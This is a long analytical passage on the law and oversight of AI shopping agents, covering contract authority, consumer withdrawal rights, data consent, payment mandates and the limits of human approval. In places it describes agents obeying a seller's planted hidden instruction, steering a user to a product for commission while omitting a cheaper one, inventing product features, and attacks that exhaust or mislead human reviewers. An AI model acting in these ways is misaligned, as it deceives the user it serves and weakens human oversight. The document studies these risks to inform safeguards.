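Maya told her agent only that she wanted a quiet washing machine. A log may show that the agent clicked "I agree" at 19:11, but it can't establish what the click committed her to. On many checkout pages, one click accepts the price (£430 in this case), the shop's terms of sale and sometimes a request to share the buyer's data with advertisers.

By then Maya already has a contract with the company that provides the agent. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes that contract from the ones a user later makes through the agent. Her contract with the shop determines whether she owes it £430, while her contract with the provider determines whether she can complain that the agent doesn't work properly.

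### Actual and apparent authority

A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told them to do. Instructions are never complete, so the law adds implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands to be part of the job. Riedl and Desai describe an agent whose principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for up to $100. The US Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An agent who picks UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable lately has probably stayed within their authority, although the principal never mentioned UPS. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to repay the extra $50.

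Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent. It arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead someone to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. An agent cannot create it just by claiming to have it. Suppose Maya's brother has bought things for her at a local shop for years, and she has always paid the bill. She then privately tells him to spend no more than £450. If he orders a £600 machine, the shop can make her pay, because nobody told it about the limit.

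Software can neither agree to act for Maya nor pay for its mistakes, so lawmakers usually treat it as the user's tool, like a fax machine, rather than as a person acting on the user's behalf. In the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the UN's trade law commission describes automated systems as tools with no legal personality or will of their own (UNCITRAL, 2025). Whatever the tool sends counts as coming from the person who uses it.

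Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, accepts that software isn't a legal person but still applies the European rules on representation. On that view, the agent's click binds the user only if it falls within the authority she gave or if apparent authority applies.

The two approaches give the same answer when the agent follows its instructions. They differ if Maya sets a limit of £450 and the agent spends £600 at a shop that knew nothing about the limit. On Rida's approach, the shop has to point to something Maya did that made the purchase look authorised, such as giving the agent her password and card. If the agent is only a tool, the order is Maya's from the start, and she has to find a legal reason to escape it. The shop would probably win on either approach, but treating the agent as a tool makes the result easier to predict.

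The provider is a company, so it could also be Maya's legal agent. The law firm Bristows raises this possibility in its *Spotlight on agentic AI* and notes that the CMA's guidance does not discuss it or question whether contracts that AI agents make are valid. In Britain, the answer therefore depends mostly on general contract law, under which courts usually hold people to what they appear to have agreed.

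### How software makes binding contracts

American states have long allowed software to form contracts. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the act, published in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person and a program can also form a contract. The ordinary law that applies to a contract determines its terms, according to the Colorado version in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*.

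Section 14 thus removes the objection that no human looked at the order, but it does not address a program that buys the wrong thing. In their commentary, the drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left courts to adapt to them.

Under section 10 of the UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with a shop's automated system can cancel if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule covers only errors by an individual, so it would help Maya if she typed "11" instead of "1" herself, but not if her agent made the error. The agent's error falls under the general law of mistake, which is usually hard to invoke unless the other side knew or should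 have known that something was wrong.

UNCITRAL adopted its model law in 2024 as a template for national legislation, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 5 resembles section 14. Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance on who an automated action is attributed to. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry out that action, even if the result was unexpected. To identify this person, the guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If Maya uses Muse to buy a washing machine, the order is attributed to her, even though Meta operates the computer on which Muse runs.

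Article 8 deals with unexpected actions, and countries can leave it out. It stops the seller from relying on an order if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The European Law Institute wrote its model rules specifically for consumers. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 6 requires the agent's supplier to let the user confirm each contract or object to it, unless she opts out. Article 22 limits the user's responsibility when an agent departs from reasonable expectations. In the institute's summary, this protection doesn't depend on what the seller knew. The table applies the three texts to three orders, assuming the shop didn't know about Maya's £450 limit.

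| What the agent does | Does the order bind Maya under the UETA? | Under UNCITRAL's model law, with Article 8? | Under the European Law Institute's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders eleven machines for her flat | Probably not, because of the law of mistake | Probably not | Probably not |
| Orders one machine for £600 | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Obeys a hidden instruction that the seller planted | Probably not, because of the seller's fraud | No | Probably not |

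They differ on the middle row. The shop received a normal order for one washing machine and did nothing wrong, yet under the institute's rules it could lose the sale. Sophia Tang, a law professor, questioned at the webinar whether this was fair to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, cautioned that some of the rules might go too far and hold back innovation. Their concern is reasonable when Maya can return the machine anyway. The extra protection matters more for a non-refundable flight, where the mistake could cost her the whole fare.

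Maya may instead have a claim against the provider. Slides from the University of Reading (2023) on the project behind the rules suggest treating an agent that makes unexpected decisions as a digital product that doesn't conform to its contract. But they raise the question of what remedy would follow, since repairing the software doesn't undo the purchase.

If the seller uses software too, a court has to decide what "the seller knew" means. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a technical fault. The judges asked what the programmer on the winning side had known or believed when he wrote the program, and they refused to cancel the trades on the ground of mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, but when Maya's agent and a shop's agent work out their own steps, what a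 programmer knew months earlier is little help in judging any particular order. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

### Vague instructions and purchases that miss the point

Authority to search doesn't normally include authority to buy, so the verb in an instruction can be important. Riedl and Desai mention a journalist who was testing a shopping agent and asked it to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. The agent bought a dozen for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

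Suppose Maya says, "Get me something nice for my nephew's birthday." She has authorised a purchase without saying what to buy or how much to spend, so the agent has implied authority to buy what it could reasonably understand her to want. If its memory shows that she usually spends about £25, a £30 model kit is within its authority, but a £300 drone isn't. If the agent orders the drone anyway, the contract probably still binds Maya, because the toy shop sees an ordinary order and doesn't know what she asked for or usually spends. The vagueness of her request matters mainly between her and the provider.

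In Europe, Maya may not need to argue about authority. Under the EU's *Consumer Rights Directive*, someone who buys goods online can generally withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The UK has kept the same rule. She would get the price back, though she may have to pay the return postage. The United States has no such general right for online purchases, so an American buyer depends mostly on the shop's returns policy.

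Using an agent doesn't take the right away. The European Law Institute points out that, under EU case law, a person's actual knowledge doesn't affect whether she counts as a consumer. A shopper with a well-informed agent therefore keeps her protection. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026) reports that the CMA also starts from the position that consumer law applies whether a person or a bot makes the decision.

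But the agent's choice of product can remove the right to withdraw. The directive excludes goods made to the buyer's specifications, so if the agent orders a mug with the nephew's name on it, Maya can't withdraw. It also excludes concert tickets for a fixed date and most hotel bookings. An agent with only a vague instruction should therefore prefer things its user can send back.

A purchase can also follow the user's instructions but defeat their purpose. Suppose the agent finds a quiet machine for £430 that meets every condition Maya stated, but it is 60 cm wide and the gap under her worktop is 58 cm. A human agent who knew the width of the gap could not reasonably have thought she wanted this machine, so the purchase would be outside their actual authority. If the gap's width is in the AI agent's memory, Maya has a good argument that the agent failed her, but a much weaker one against the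 shop, which did not know the width.

Whether such a purchase counts as "unexpected" depends on the definition. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer three in a working draft for contracts between businesses. They give different answers when applied to Maya's machine:

| An outcome is unexpected if it… | The machine that doesn't fit |
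|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract between the parties | Expected, unless her contract with the shop mentions the gap |
| is something the parties could not reasonably expect | Arguable, since Maya would expect the agent to check the size but the shop can't know the width of the gap |
| departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Unexpected, if her objective included a machine that fits |

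Some versions of the draft also bind the user to the order unless she promptly tells the other side that she rejects it. A similar time limit would suit consumers too, if it started when the user learned of the purchase, which may not be until the machine arrives. Under the directive, Maya can withdraw from this purchase for any reason, including her own failure to mention the gap.

### Terms that nobody read

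A person who sends someone to buy a washing machine can expect them to accept the shop's usual terms on delivery and payment. The same instruction doesn't authorise them to accept a £15-a-month service plan in paragraph 38 of those terms. Whether the plan binds the person who sent them depends partly on whether the shop gave proper notice of it.

In agency law, notice to a human agent who has authority to receive it generally counts as notice to the principal, as does much of what the agent learns on the job. No settled rule extends this to software. Under the closest rule, Section 15 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, an electronic message is received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, even if no individual knows it is there. An email to Maya's inbox would meet this test even if only her agent opened it. A notice that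 appeared briefly in the agent's browser on a remote server might not, unless she could find it in the agent's records.

Courts ask not only whether a message arrived but also whether the shop made a term clear enough. American judges usually ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed the link to the terms. Software can read pale grey text at the foot of a page as easily as a headline. If courts asked what the software could read, a shop could hide a harsh term from every human customer and still enforce it against anyone who used an agent. Rida argues that courts should keep asking what a human would notice. This seems right, because the shop chose where to put the term and loses nothing by showing it clearly.

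Under EU and British law, unfair terms do not bind consumers, even when the terms are clear, and an agent cannot waive that protection for its user by clicking to accept them.

The order button raises a different problem because the directive requires the consumer to "explicitly acknowledge" that an order means she has to pay. If the shop doesn't arrange this, the contract doesn't bind her. Busch says it remains unclear whether an agent can acknowledge this for its user or she has to do it herself. Until a court or a new law settles the question, a shop that sells to agents in the EU risks being unable to make some customers pay. Asking the user to confirm each order avoids the risk but makes the agent less convenient.

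How long Maya has to withdraw also depends on whether informing her agent counts as informing her. A shop must inform the consumer of her right to withdraw, and if it doesn't, the withdrawal period lasts up to 12 months longer. Maya therefore has 14 days from delivery if informing the agent is enough, but may have more than a year if it isn't. The directive also requires the shop to send her a confirmation of the contract that she can keep, so the shop can protect itself by including the withdrawal information and emailing the confirmation to her directly.

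### Consent to data sharing

Data protection law is stricter about consent than contract law, which often holds people to terms they never read. In the EU and the UK, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Suppose a shop's page asks visitors to share their data with 200 advertising partners, and Maya's agent clicks "accept all" because that is the quickest way to reach the washing machine listings.

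Maya authorised a purchase. The shop can use her name and address to deliver the machine without asking for her consent, because it needs them to carry out the contract. It doesn't need to share her browsing data with advertisers, so her permission to buy doesn't cover that sharing. Showing the privacy notice to her agent doesn't inform Maya unless the agent tells her what is in it.

An agent could probably pass on a choice that Maya had already made. If she had told it to accept cookies that count visitors and refuse those for advertising, her choice would be fairly specific and the agent would only be communicating it. An instruction to accept whatever is needed to open the page is neither specific nor informed. Health data and other sensitive information require explicit consent, which is harder still to infer from a general setting. Maya also can't consent on behalf of her nephew's parents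 to the sharing of his address.

The 14-day period doesn't apply to this kind of consent. Maya can withdraw it at any time, and the shop must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. But she has to know that the agent agreed to something, and withdrawal doesn't undo earlier sharing, so 200 companies may each have kept a copy of her data. Agents should therefore refuse optional sharing by default. For services that people get in exchange for their data, the European Law Institute suggests going further and designing agents so that they can't complete the contract until the user has expressly consented.

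### A subscription that renews

Suppose Maya asks her agent to buy washing powder as cheaply as possible. The agent saves £5 on delivery by joining the shop's delivery club, which is free for a month and then costs £8.99 a month. If nobody cancels, she pays £98.89 in membership fees in the first year (11 × £8.99).

Her request for the cheapest option arguably covers a free trial that the agent cancels in time. It doesn't cover open-ended payments, which defeat the purpose of the request. But the shop knows only that a customer joined, so the membership probably binds her unless the shop failed to make the price clear. The renewals need no further click because the original agreement provides for them. An agent that chooses to sign a new contract each year, however, needs authority each time.

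The agent that signed Maya up for the club may also manage her inbox. If the shop emails a reminder before the trial ends, the agent may file it as routine, and Maya may miss her best chance to leave. Under a rule like section 15 of the UETA, the reminder would still count as received.

In Europe, Maya still has a right to withdraw, but it may expire before she has to pay. For a service, the 14 days normally start when the contract begins, so they end during the free month. In a 2023 case against Sofatutor, an online learning company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer gets only one right to withdraw when a free trial turns into a paid subscription, unless the company didn't tell her clearly at the start that she would have to pay. Whether Maya gets a second withdrawal period may therefore depend on whether clearly informing her agent counts as clearly informing her. In the UK,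 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for reminders and for a new cooling-off period when a trial becomes a paid contract. US federal law requires a seller to get the customer's express informed consent before charging for a subscription of this kind, so the outcome may again depend on whether the agent's consent counts as the customer's.

The European Law Institute treated automatic renewals as a familiar matter that existing rules cover. That is fair when a person signs up for a subscription herself, but less so when her agent signs her up and she doesn't know the subscription exists. An agent's authority to join a trial should have an end date, after which the agent must cancel the subscription or ask the user whether to keep it.

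### Recording authority in advance

Payment schemes try to prevent arguments about what the user allowed by having her sign a record of it beforehand. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, uses the intent, cart and payment mandates described earlier. In the first version of the protocol, a purchase that takes place while Maya is asleep would work like this:

1. Maya tells the agent what she wants. The agent writes down its understanding, for example "one quiet washing machine, under £450, refundable, from any of three named shops, before Friday at 6 p.m."
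2. She checks the text and approves it on her phone, which signs it with a private key. This is the intent mandate. If anyone changes a word afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. The agent presents the mandate to a shop. If the request is unclear, the shop can insist that Maya come back and confirm what she wants.
4. The shop prepares a basket with the exact machine and price, and signs it to show that it will honour the offer.
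5. The agent accepts the basket under the intent mandate. If Maya had been awake to approve the basket, she would have signed a cart mandate for that machine at that price.
6. A payment mandate tells the card network and her bank that an agent is involved and whether she was present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask her to confirm.

In a dispute, these records settle some questions much better than others:

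| Maya's complaint | What the records can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "I never asked for this." | Her phone signed the request | Who was holding the phone, and whether she read the text |
| "It spent too much." | The limit and the price | Whether the limit included delivery, if the text doesn't say |
| "It bought two." | Both orders used the same mandate | Whether £450 was the limit for each order or for both together |
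| "It isn't quiet." | She asked for a quiet machine and got this model | What she meant by "quiet" |
| "I had already cancelled." | When she cancelled and when the payment went through | Whether the shop could have known |
| "It chose this one for the commission." | Which machine the agent chose | Why the agent chose it |

The mandate is strong evidence of actual authority on anything a computer can check, such as a price, a shop's name or a deadline. It also narrows apparent authority, because a shop that has seen a signed limit of £450 can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend £600. A shop that has seen only a saved card might reasonably believe it.

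The evidence of Maya's consent is weaker, because the agent wrote the text she signed. If the agent turned "quiet" into "spin noise below 75 decibels", her signature would support a meaning she didn't intend, and the shop could fairly rely on that signature. A mandate to buy also doesn't show that she accepted a service plan or agreed to share her data. Payment law and the card network's rules, not the mandate, determine who bears the loss from a mistaken payment.

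The EU's digital identity wallet could carry a similar record with official backing. Rida gives the example of an attestation that "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a shop could check online. The attestation could also limit how long the authority lasts and which actions it covers. An official record would make it harder to dispute who gave the authority, but it would not clarify a vague instruction any better than a private mandate would. Rida expects businesses' acceptance to be gradual.

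European payment law generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, such as a fingerprint together with a registered phone, and ties the approval to a specific amount and payee. When Maya signs an intent mandate for a purchase to be made while she is away, she knows neither the final price nor which of the three shops will be paid. Her signature therefore may not be enough for her bank, even if it gives the agent all the authority that contract law requires. Busch lists authorisation and customer authentication among the issues that EU law still has to resolve for agents.

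## Human oversight and approval

A signed limit shows the shop and the bank what Maya allows, but it can't show whether the agent chose well within that limit. Most products therefore also promise human oversight, a term people use for three different things. Maya can approve each action before the agent takes it. She can set limits in advance, such as a maximum price or a list of shops, and let the agent act freely within them. The provider can also monitor all its agents together for failures that no single user could see.

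| What goes wrong | Maya's approval | Her limits | The provider's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a £600 machine | Stops it if she reads the price | Stop it | Rarely needed |
| It picks a machine too wide for the gap | Stops it only if the request shows the width and she remembers the gap | Stop it only if she set a maximum width | Unlikely to notice, since the order looks normal |
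| It picks B for the commission | Unlikely to stop it | Don't stop it, because £430 is within her limit | Could reveal the pattern across many orders |
| A fake listing fools thousands of agents | Each user sees only her own order | Don't stop it if the price is low enough | Could stop it for everyone |

Maya has to attend to every approval request, but she has to think about limits only when she sets or reviews them. Monitoring takes none of her attention, though it requires her to trust a provider that may earn the commission on B.

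The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes layered protections, in which suppliers build in basic ones and users add more detailed controls. The CMA expects businesses to monitor their agents and correct faults promptly, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out that the CMA's guidance isn't legally binding. Meta has agreed to a voluntary scheme under which it reports to the ICO on Muse's technology, its user experience and the feedback it receives. This allows an outside body to question the company, but the ICO's concern is personal data, and a biased ranking can cause harm even if no personal data is misused.

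### Controls in current products

Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. It reaches other services through "connectors", and the user decides which ones to switch on and how much access each gets. According to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026), the BBC's technology editor tried Muse for a week and found its constant requests for permission reassuring but annoying. Users can reduce the requests by giving Muse more freedom in the settings.

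Some systems let people do more than accept or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build agents. One is a confirmation, and the other returns control to a person, who can change the details before the agent continues. With the second option, Maya could keep the machine and move the delivery to Saturday without starting again. Microsoft's experimental web agent, Magentic-UI, also lets users edit the plan before work begins and take over the browser partway through.

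A bank or card network can enforce a spending cap even when the agent has misunderstood the request or a seller has fooled it. A permission can also expire once the task is done. In a summary of its talks with companies, the DRCF (2026) gives the example of a mortgage search that ends once the customer has a mortgage. The same rule would stop Maya's agent from buying a second washing machine a week after the first.

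Undo is the least dependable control in shopping. An agent can empty a basket, but reversing a paid order requires a cancellation or a return, which depends on the shop, the law and the type of product. Nobody can take back an address that the agent has already given to a seller.

When Muse launched in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must make it easy for people to control what an agent can access and how much it does alone. They must also explain what effect each choice will have. The CMA encouraged users to check their permission and approval settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards. It also published joint tips with the ICO:

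- Weigh the benefits against the risks, since agents make mistakes, and acting autonomously can magnify them.
- Find the settings that control when the agent needs approval, and remember that the most limited mode is available as a starting point.
- Check what information and tools the agent wants, and whether the permission covers one task or continues.

The remaining tips, as KBY Technologies paraphrases them, are to connect only a few accounts at first, check whether conversations can be used for training or advertising, learn how to edit or delete the agent's memory, and think about other people's information before sharing it.

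This is sensible advice for someone trying an agent for the first time. But the most limited mode also produces the most approval requests, and it protects people only as long as they read those requests.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that never asks will sometimes make expensive mistakes, and one that always asks saves little work. A simple rule compares the two costs. Let p be the chance that the agent is about to make an error, L the loss if it does, d the chance that the user notices the error when asked, and c the cost of interrupting her. Without asking, the expected loss is p × L. With asking, she pays c and still suffers the errors she misses, for a total of c + (1 − d) × p × L. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

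d × p × L > c

Suppose that 4% of the agent's choices are errors, each costing Maya £30, and that checking an approval request properly takes £1 worth of her time. Each request would save her £1.20 on average if she noticed every error, but only 60p if she noticed half, which is less than the time is worth. The requests are worthwhile only if she catches more than five in six errors.

| Case | p | L | d | Expected saving | Worth £1 of her time? |
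|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She notices every error | 4% | £30 | 100% | £1.20 | Yes |
| She notices half of them | 4% | £30 | 50% | £0.60 | No |
| A more reliable agent | 1% | £30 | 100% | £0.30 | No |
| A mistake she can reverse for £10 | 4% | £10 | 100% | £0.40 | No |
| A non-refundable £600 flight | 4% | £600 | 50% | £12.00 | Yes |

The rule also explains how approval becomes a formality. Suppose the provider makes its agent ask before every purchase. Maya can't avoid the requests, but she can choose not to read them. If reading a request costs her £1 and saves 60p, the sensible choice is to click approve without reading. Clicking takes almost no effort, so she has no reason to complain, and d falls towards zero. The log still records an approval each time. A more reliable agent makes this worse, because each request is less likely to contain an error and she has even less reason to read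 it.

A provider may lose customers if its agent interrupts them too often, while the £30 loss falls on Maya, so the provider may prefer the agent to ask too seldom. The provider may also want Maya's approval on record in case of a dispute, whether or not that approval would shift any liability to her.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) extends this sort of calculation to tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten correctly only 60% of the time. Checking after every step is tedious, but checking only at the end means searching the whole record for the first mistake and redoing the work that followed. The paper's model schedules checks to minimise total expected time. In a test with 48 people and three simulated tasks, one of them managing a shopping basket, this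 schedule cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it.

Their model assumes that a person who checks a step will see whether it is correct, which in effect sets d at 100%. A smaller study by the same researchers shows why that can be too high. In one travel task, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July, so anyone who read only the list would have approved the wrong date. In another, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it wasn't clear whether that was an error.

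### Whether people catch the errors

The clearest measurement of d comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they caught the fault in just 28 of 71 cases (39%). At that rate, asking Maya about her £30 errors would save 47p for each £1 of her attention.

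In 79% of the cases where people missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when people caught the fault and 5.8 when they missed it. Skill in the programming language also made a difference, but regular use of AI agents did not. This is a problem for shopping, because people often delegate the purchases they know least about.

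An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the exact rate means little. Feedback may also have helped, since the overall catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Shoppers seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them when they have missed a better product.

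People miss errors in everyday web tasks as well as in programming, which is harder to check than a simple purchase. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of the agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, one participant used the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

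The researchers then built an improved display that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and stated the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. When they wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks reassured people even where the agent had ticked a requirement wrongly. With 12 participants, these differences are uncertain, but a clearer explanation doesn't guarantee a better check. Many participants who accepted wrong answers in the second study said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

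Supervision can still help. In Tang and Chen's experiment on misleading web pages, people who supervised an agent avoided 10 of the 16 types of trick more often than people who worked alone, four equally often and two less often. The gain was large for harmful default settings, which supervisors avoided 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Much of the improvement came from supervisors stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. They also nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, such as placing an order. A few requests at important moments may therefore hold people's attention better than frequent ones.

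### Approval fatigue

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing two safety systems for the same agent. One refers five actions a day to a human reviewer, who reads each carefully. The other refers 500, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is clicking "approve" from habit. A dangerous action is then more likely to get through the second system, even though it looks stricter. In the rule, d depends on how many other requests the user has received, so each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less useful.

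*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. But they do show that approval requests can fail to protect users when they are so frequent that users turn them off, or when they don't explain what the user is approving. A shopping agent has the second problem if it asks "Place this order?" without showing that the basket includes a delivery club membership.

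*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a user supervising an agent must pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. Attackers can exploit this. Google DeepMind researchers cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

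Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, which take far more actions in an hour than Maya's agent would take to buy a washing machine. One approval per purchase probably won't tire anyone. The risk is greater with a personal AI agent that also handles her email, diary and bills, because a request to spend £430 looks much like 30 requests to reply to messages. Tired users also don't necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, perhaps because they had learned where to look.

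### Reluctance to give up choice

Bartholomew cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which most consumers said they would not want an AI agent to complete a transaction on its own, although many already used AI for some part of shopping. He also cites a study of travel booking in which participants who learned that their choices were predictable picked trips that didn't match their stated preferences, to show that the decision was still theirs.

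Similarly, participants in Tang and Chen's experiment were glad to let the agent fill in forms and search through settings, but wanted to make financial decisions themselves. One wanted the agent to offer its top three choices and wait. Another refused to use it for shopping "because it's my money".

Reluctance to let agents choose could fade with use, and surveys often overstate how firmly people will hold to a preference once the alternative is convenient. But someone may accept that an agent would choose as well as she does and still want to choose for herself. An approval button only partly meets that wish, because it lets her reject the agent's choice but not make her own.

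### Whether approval puts a person in control

Providers can answer worries about autonomy by pointing out that a human approves every purchase. As an argument that Maya is in control, this has five premises:

1. The agent can't buy anything until Maya approves it.
2. She reads the request and understands it.
3. What she sees is enough to judge whether the agent chose well.
4. She can refuse without serious cost.
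5. Anyone who can judge a choice and refuse it controls that choice.

A provider can make the first premise true through engineering. Fatigue undermines the second, at least sometimes. The third fails when the agent has also selected what the user sees. The fourth is usually true when the user is buying a washing machine, but less often when she is buying a ticket for the last train home.

Suppose that machine C's retailer has blocked the agent and the commission has led the agent to choose B. The request reads: "Machine B, £430, quiet, delivery on Thursday. Approve?" Maya reads every word carefully. B is worth £480 to her, so buying it leaves her £50 better off than buying nothing. Given what she has been told, she is right to approve. She still loses £30 compared with A, which the request doesn't mention. More attention wouldn't have helped, because the request contained no error for her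 to notice. For this kind of loss, d is zero, so asking for her approval achieves nothing, however large L is.

Supervisors in Tang and Chen's experiment behaved in much this way even though the other products were a click away. Several looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen. One said that the agent had clicked on a product and that they "did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bag but later returned to the website, thought the bag might be a smaller one and decided against it.

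Maya's approval gives her control over some things, including the price she pays and whether she buys at all. She can reject B, but she can't choose between A and B, because the agent didn't show her A. A defender of approval can reply that all shoppers choose from a limited selection. A department store customer sees only what the store's buyer decided to stock, and she still controls what she buys. But that customer knows she is in one shop, and she can compare the machines on its floor. Maya sent an agent to search the market for her, so when it leaves out A, she has reason to think it found nothing better than B.

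Showing Maya more options would help only if the agent didn't pick them freely. An agent that favours B could show it beside a noisier machine at £445 to make B look like a bargain. The comparison should follow a fixed rule that ignores commissions, such as always showing the cheapest machine that meets the user's stated conditions. That rule would put A, at £380, next to B, and Maya could ask what she would get for the extra £50. She would have a little more to read, but d would no longer be zero.

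### Decisions to keep in human hands

If approval is a weak safeguard, perhaps people should never delegate certain decisions. Tang and Chen propose that disclosing personal data and accepting legal terms stay under human control, because both involve value judgments. This makes sense for sensitive data, such as health records. Applying it to all legal terms is too broad, since every online purchase comes with terms and a person who had to read them all would gain little from an agent. It would be better to reserve human control for unusual terms, such as a long contract or a waiver of refunds.

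Borrowing money is another strong candidate for user approval. The loss can be large and hard to reverse, and Wu and colleagues found that some models readily promote sponsored payday lenders. Non-refundable purchases above an amount the user has set should also require approval. L is high in all of these cases, so asking the user is worthwhile even if people miss many of the errors.

Bartholomew argues that a gift chosen by a machine risks becoming a mere delivery, because part of its meaning lies in the effort of thinking about the other person. He also sees buying fair-trade coffee or cruelty-free cosmetics as a way to express values. Even if an agent got these purchases exactly right, they would still lack some of that meaning. This is a good reason for Maya to choose her nephew's present herself, but not a good reason for a law or a provider to require it. She may have many nephews,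 or find shopping painful or exhausting, and she is the best judge of what her effort means to them.

A rule that reserves a decision for the user must also cover how the agent presents the options. If the agent finds one loan, describes it warmly and waits for a click, the user has made the decision only in a formal sense. For the few decisions that ought to stay with her, the agent should show her the search results, including the offers it would have rejected, as well as ask for her approval.

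## Accountability when an agent causes harm

Suppose Maya's agent tells her that machine B has a silent night mode. She approves the order, but the machine has no such mode. The shop points out that its listing never mentioned one. The agent provider replies that Maya approved the purchase and that another company trained the model. The model developer has never dealt with her. These points can all be true even though Maya has ended up with a machine she didn't want.

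When people ask who is responsible for harm an agent causes, they may mean any of three things. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A bank that has to refund a payment made with a stolen card is liable, although nobody blames it. A provider that never tests its agent deserves some blame even if, by luck, no user has lost money. Meta voluntarily reports to the ICO on Muse, which makes it accountable to a regulator, at least informally, without obliging it to compensate anyone.

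### The argument that nobody is responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. Applied to an AI agent, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. An AI agent works out its own steps, so its developer, provider and user neither control nor foresee the step that does the harm.
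3. The agent can't be responsible either, because it can't answer for its conduct or make amends.
4. There are no other candidates.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The second premise demands too much foresight. A dog owner who leaves her gate open can foresee that her dog may bite someone, even if she can't predict which visitor. Similarly, every provider knows that models sometimes invent facts about products, even though nobody could predict that an agent would invent a night mode for Maya's machine. The provider still chose to offer the agent and to let it make certain purchases unchecked. Maya also chose to use the agent, but she knows far less about how it fails, so her choice is a weaker reason to blame her.

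Another reply is that someone profits from the agent. Profit is a better reason for liability than for blame, since a shareholder may earn money from a mistake she had no part in. If one order in 500 goes wrong and costs the buyer £100, the provider could compensate every affected buyer at an average cost of 20p an order. Without compensation, that one buyer bears the whole loss. Having to pay for mistakes also gives the provider a reason to prevent them.

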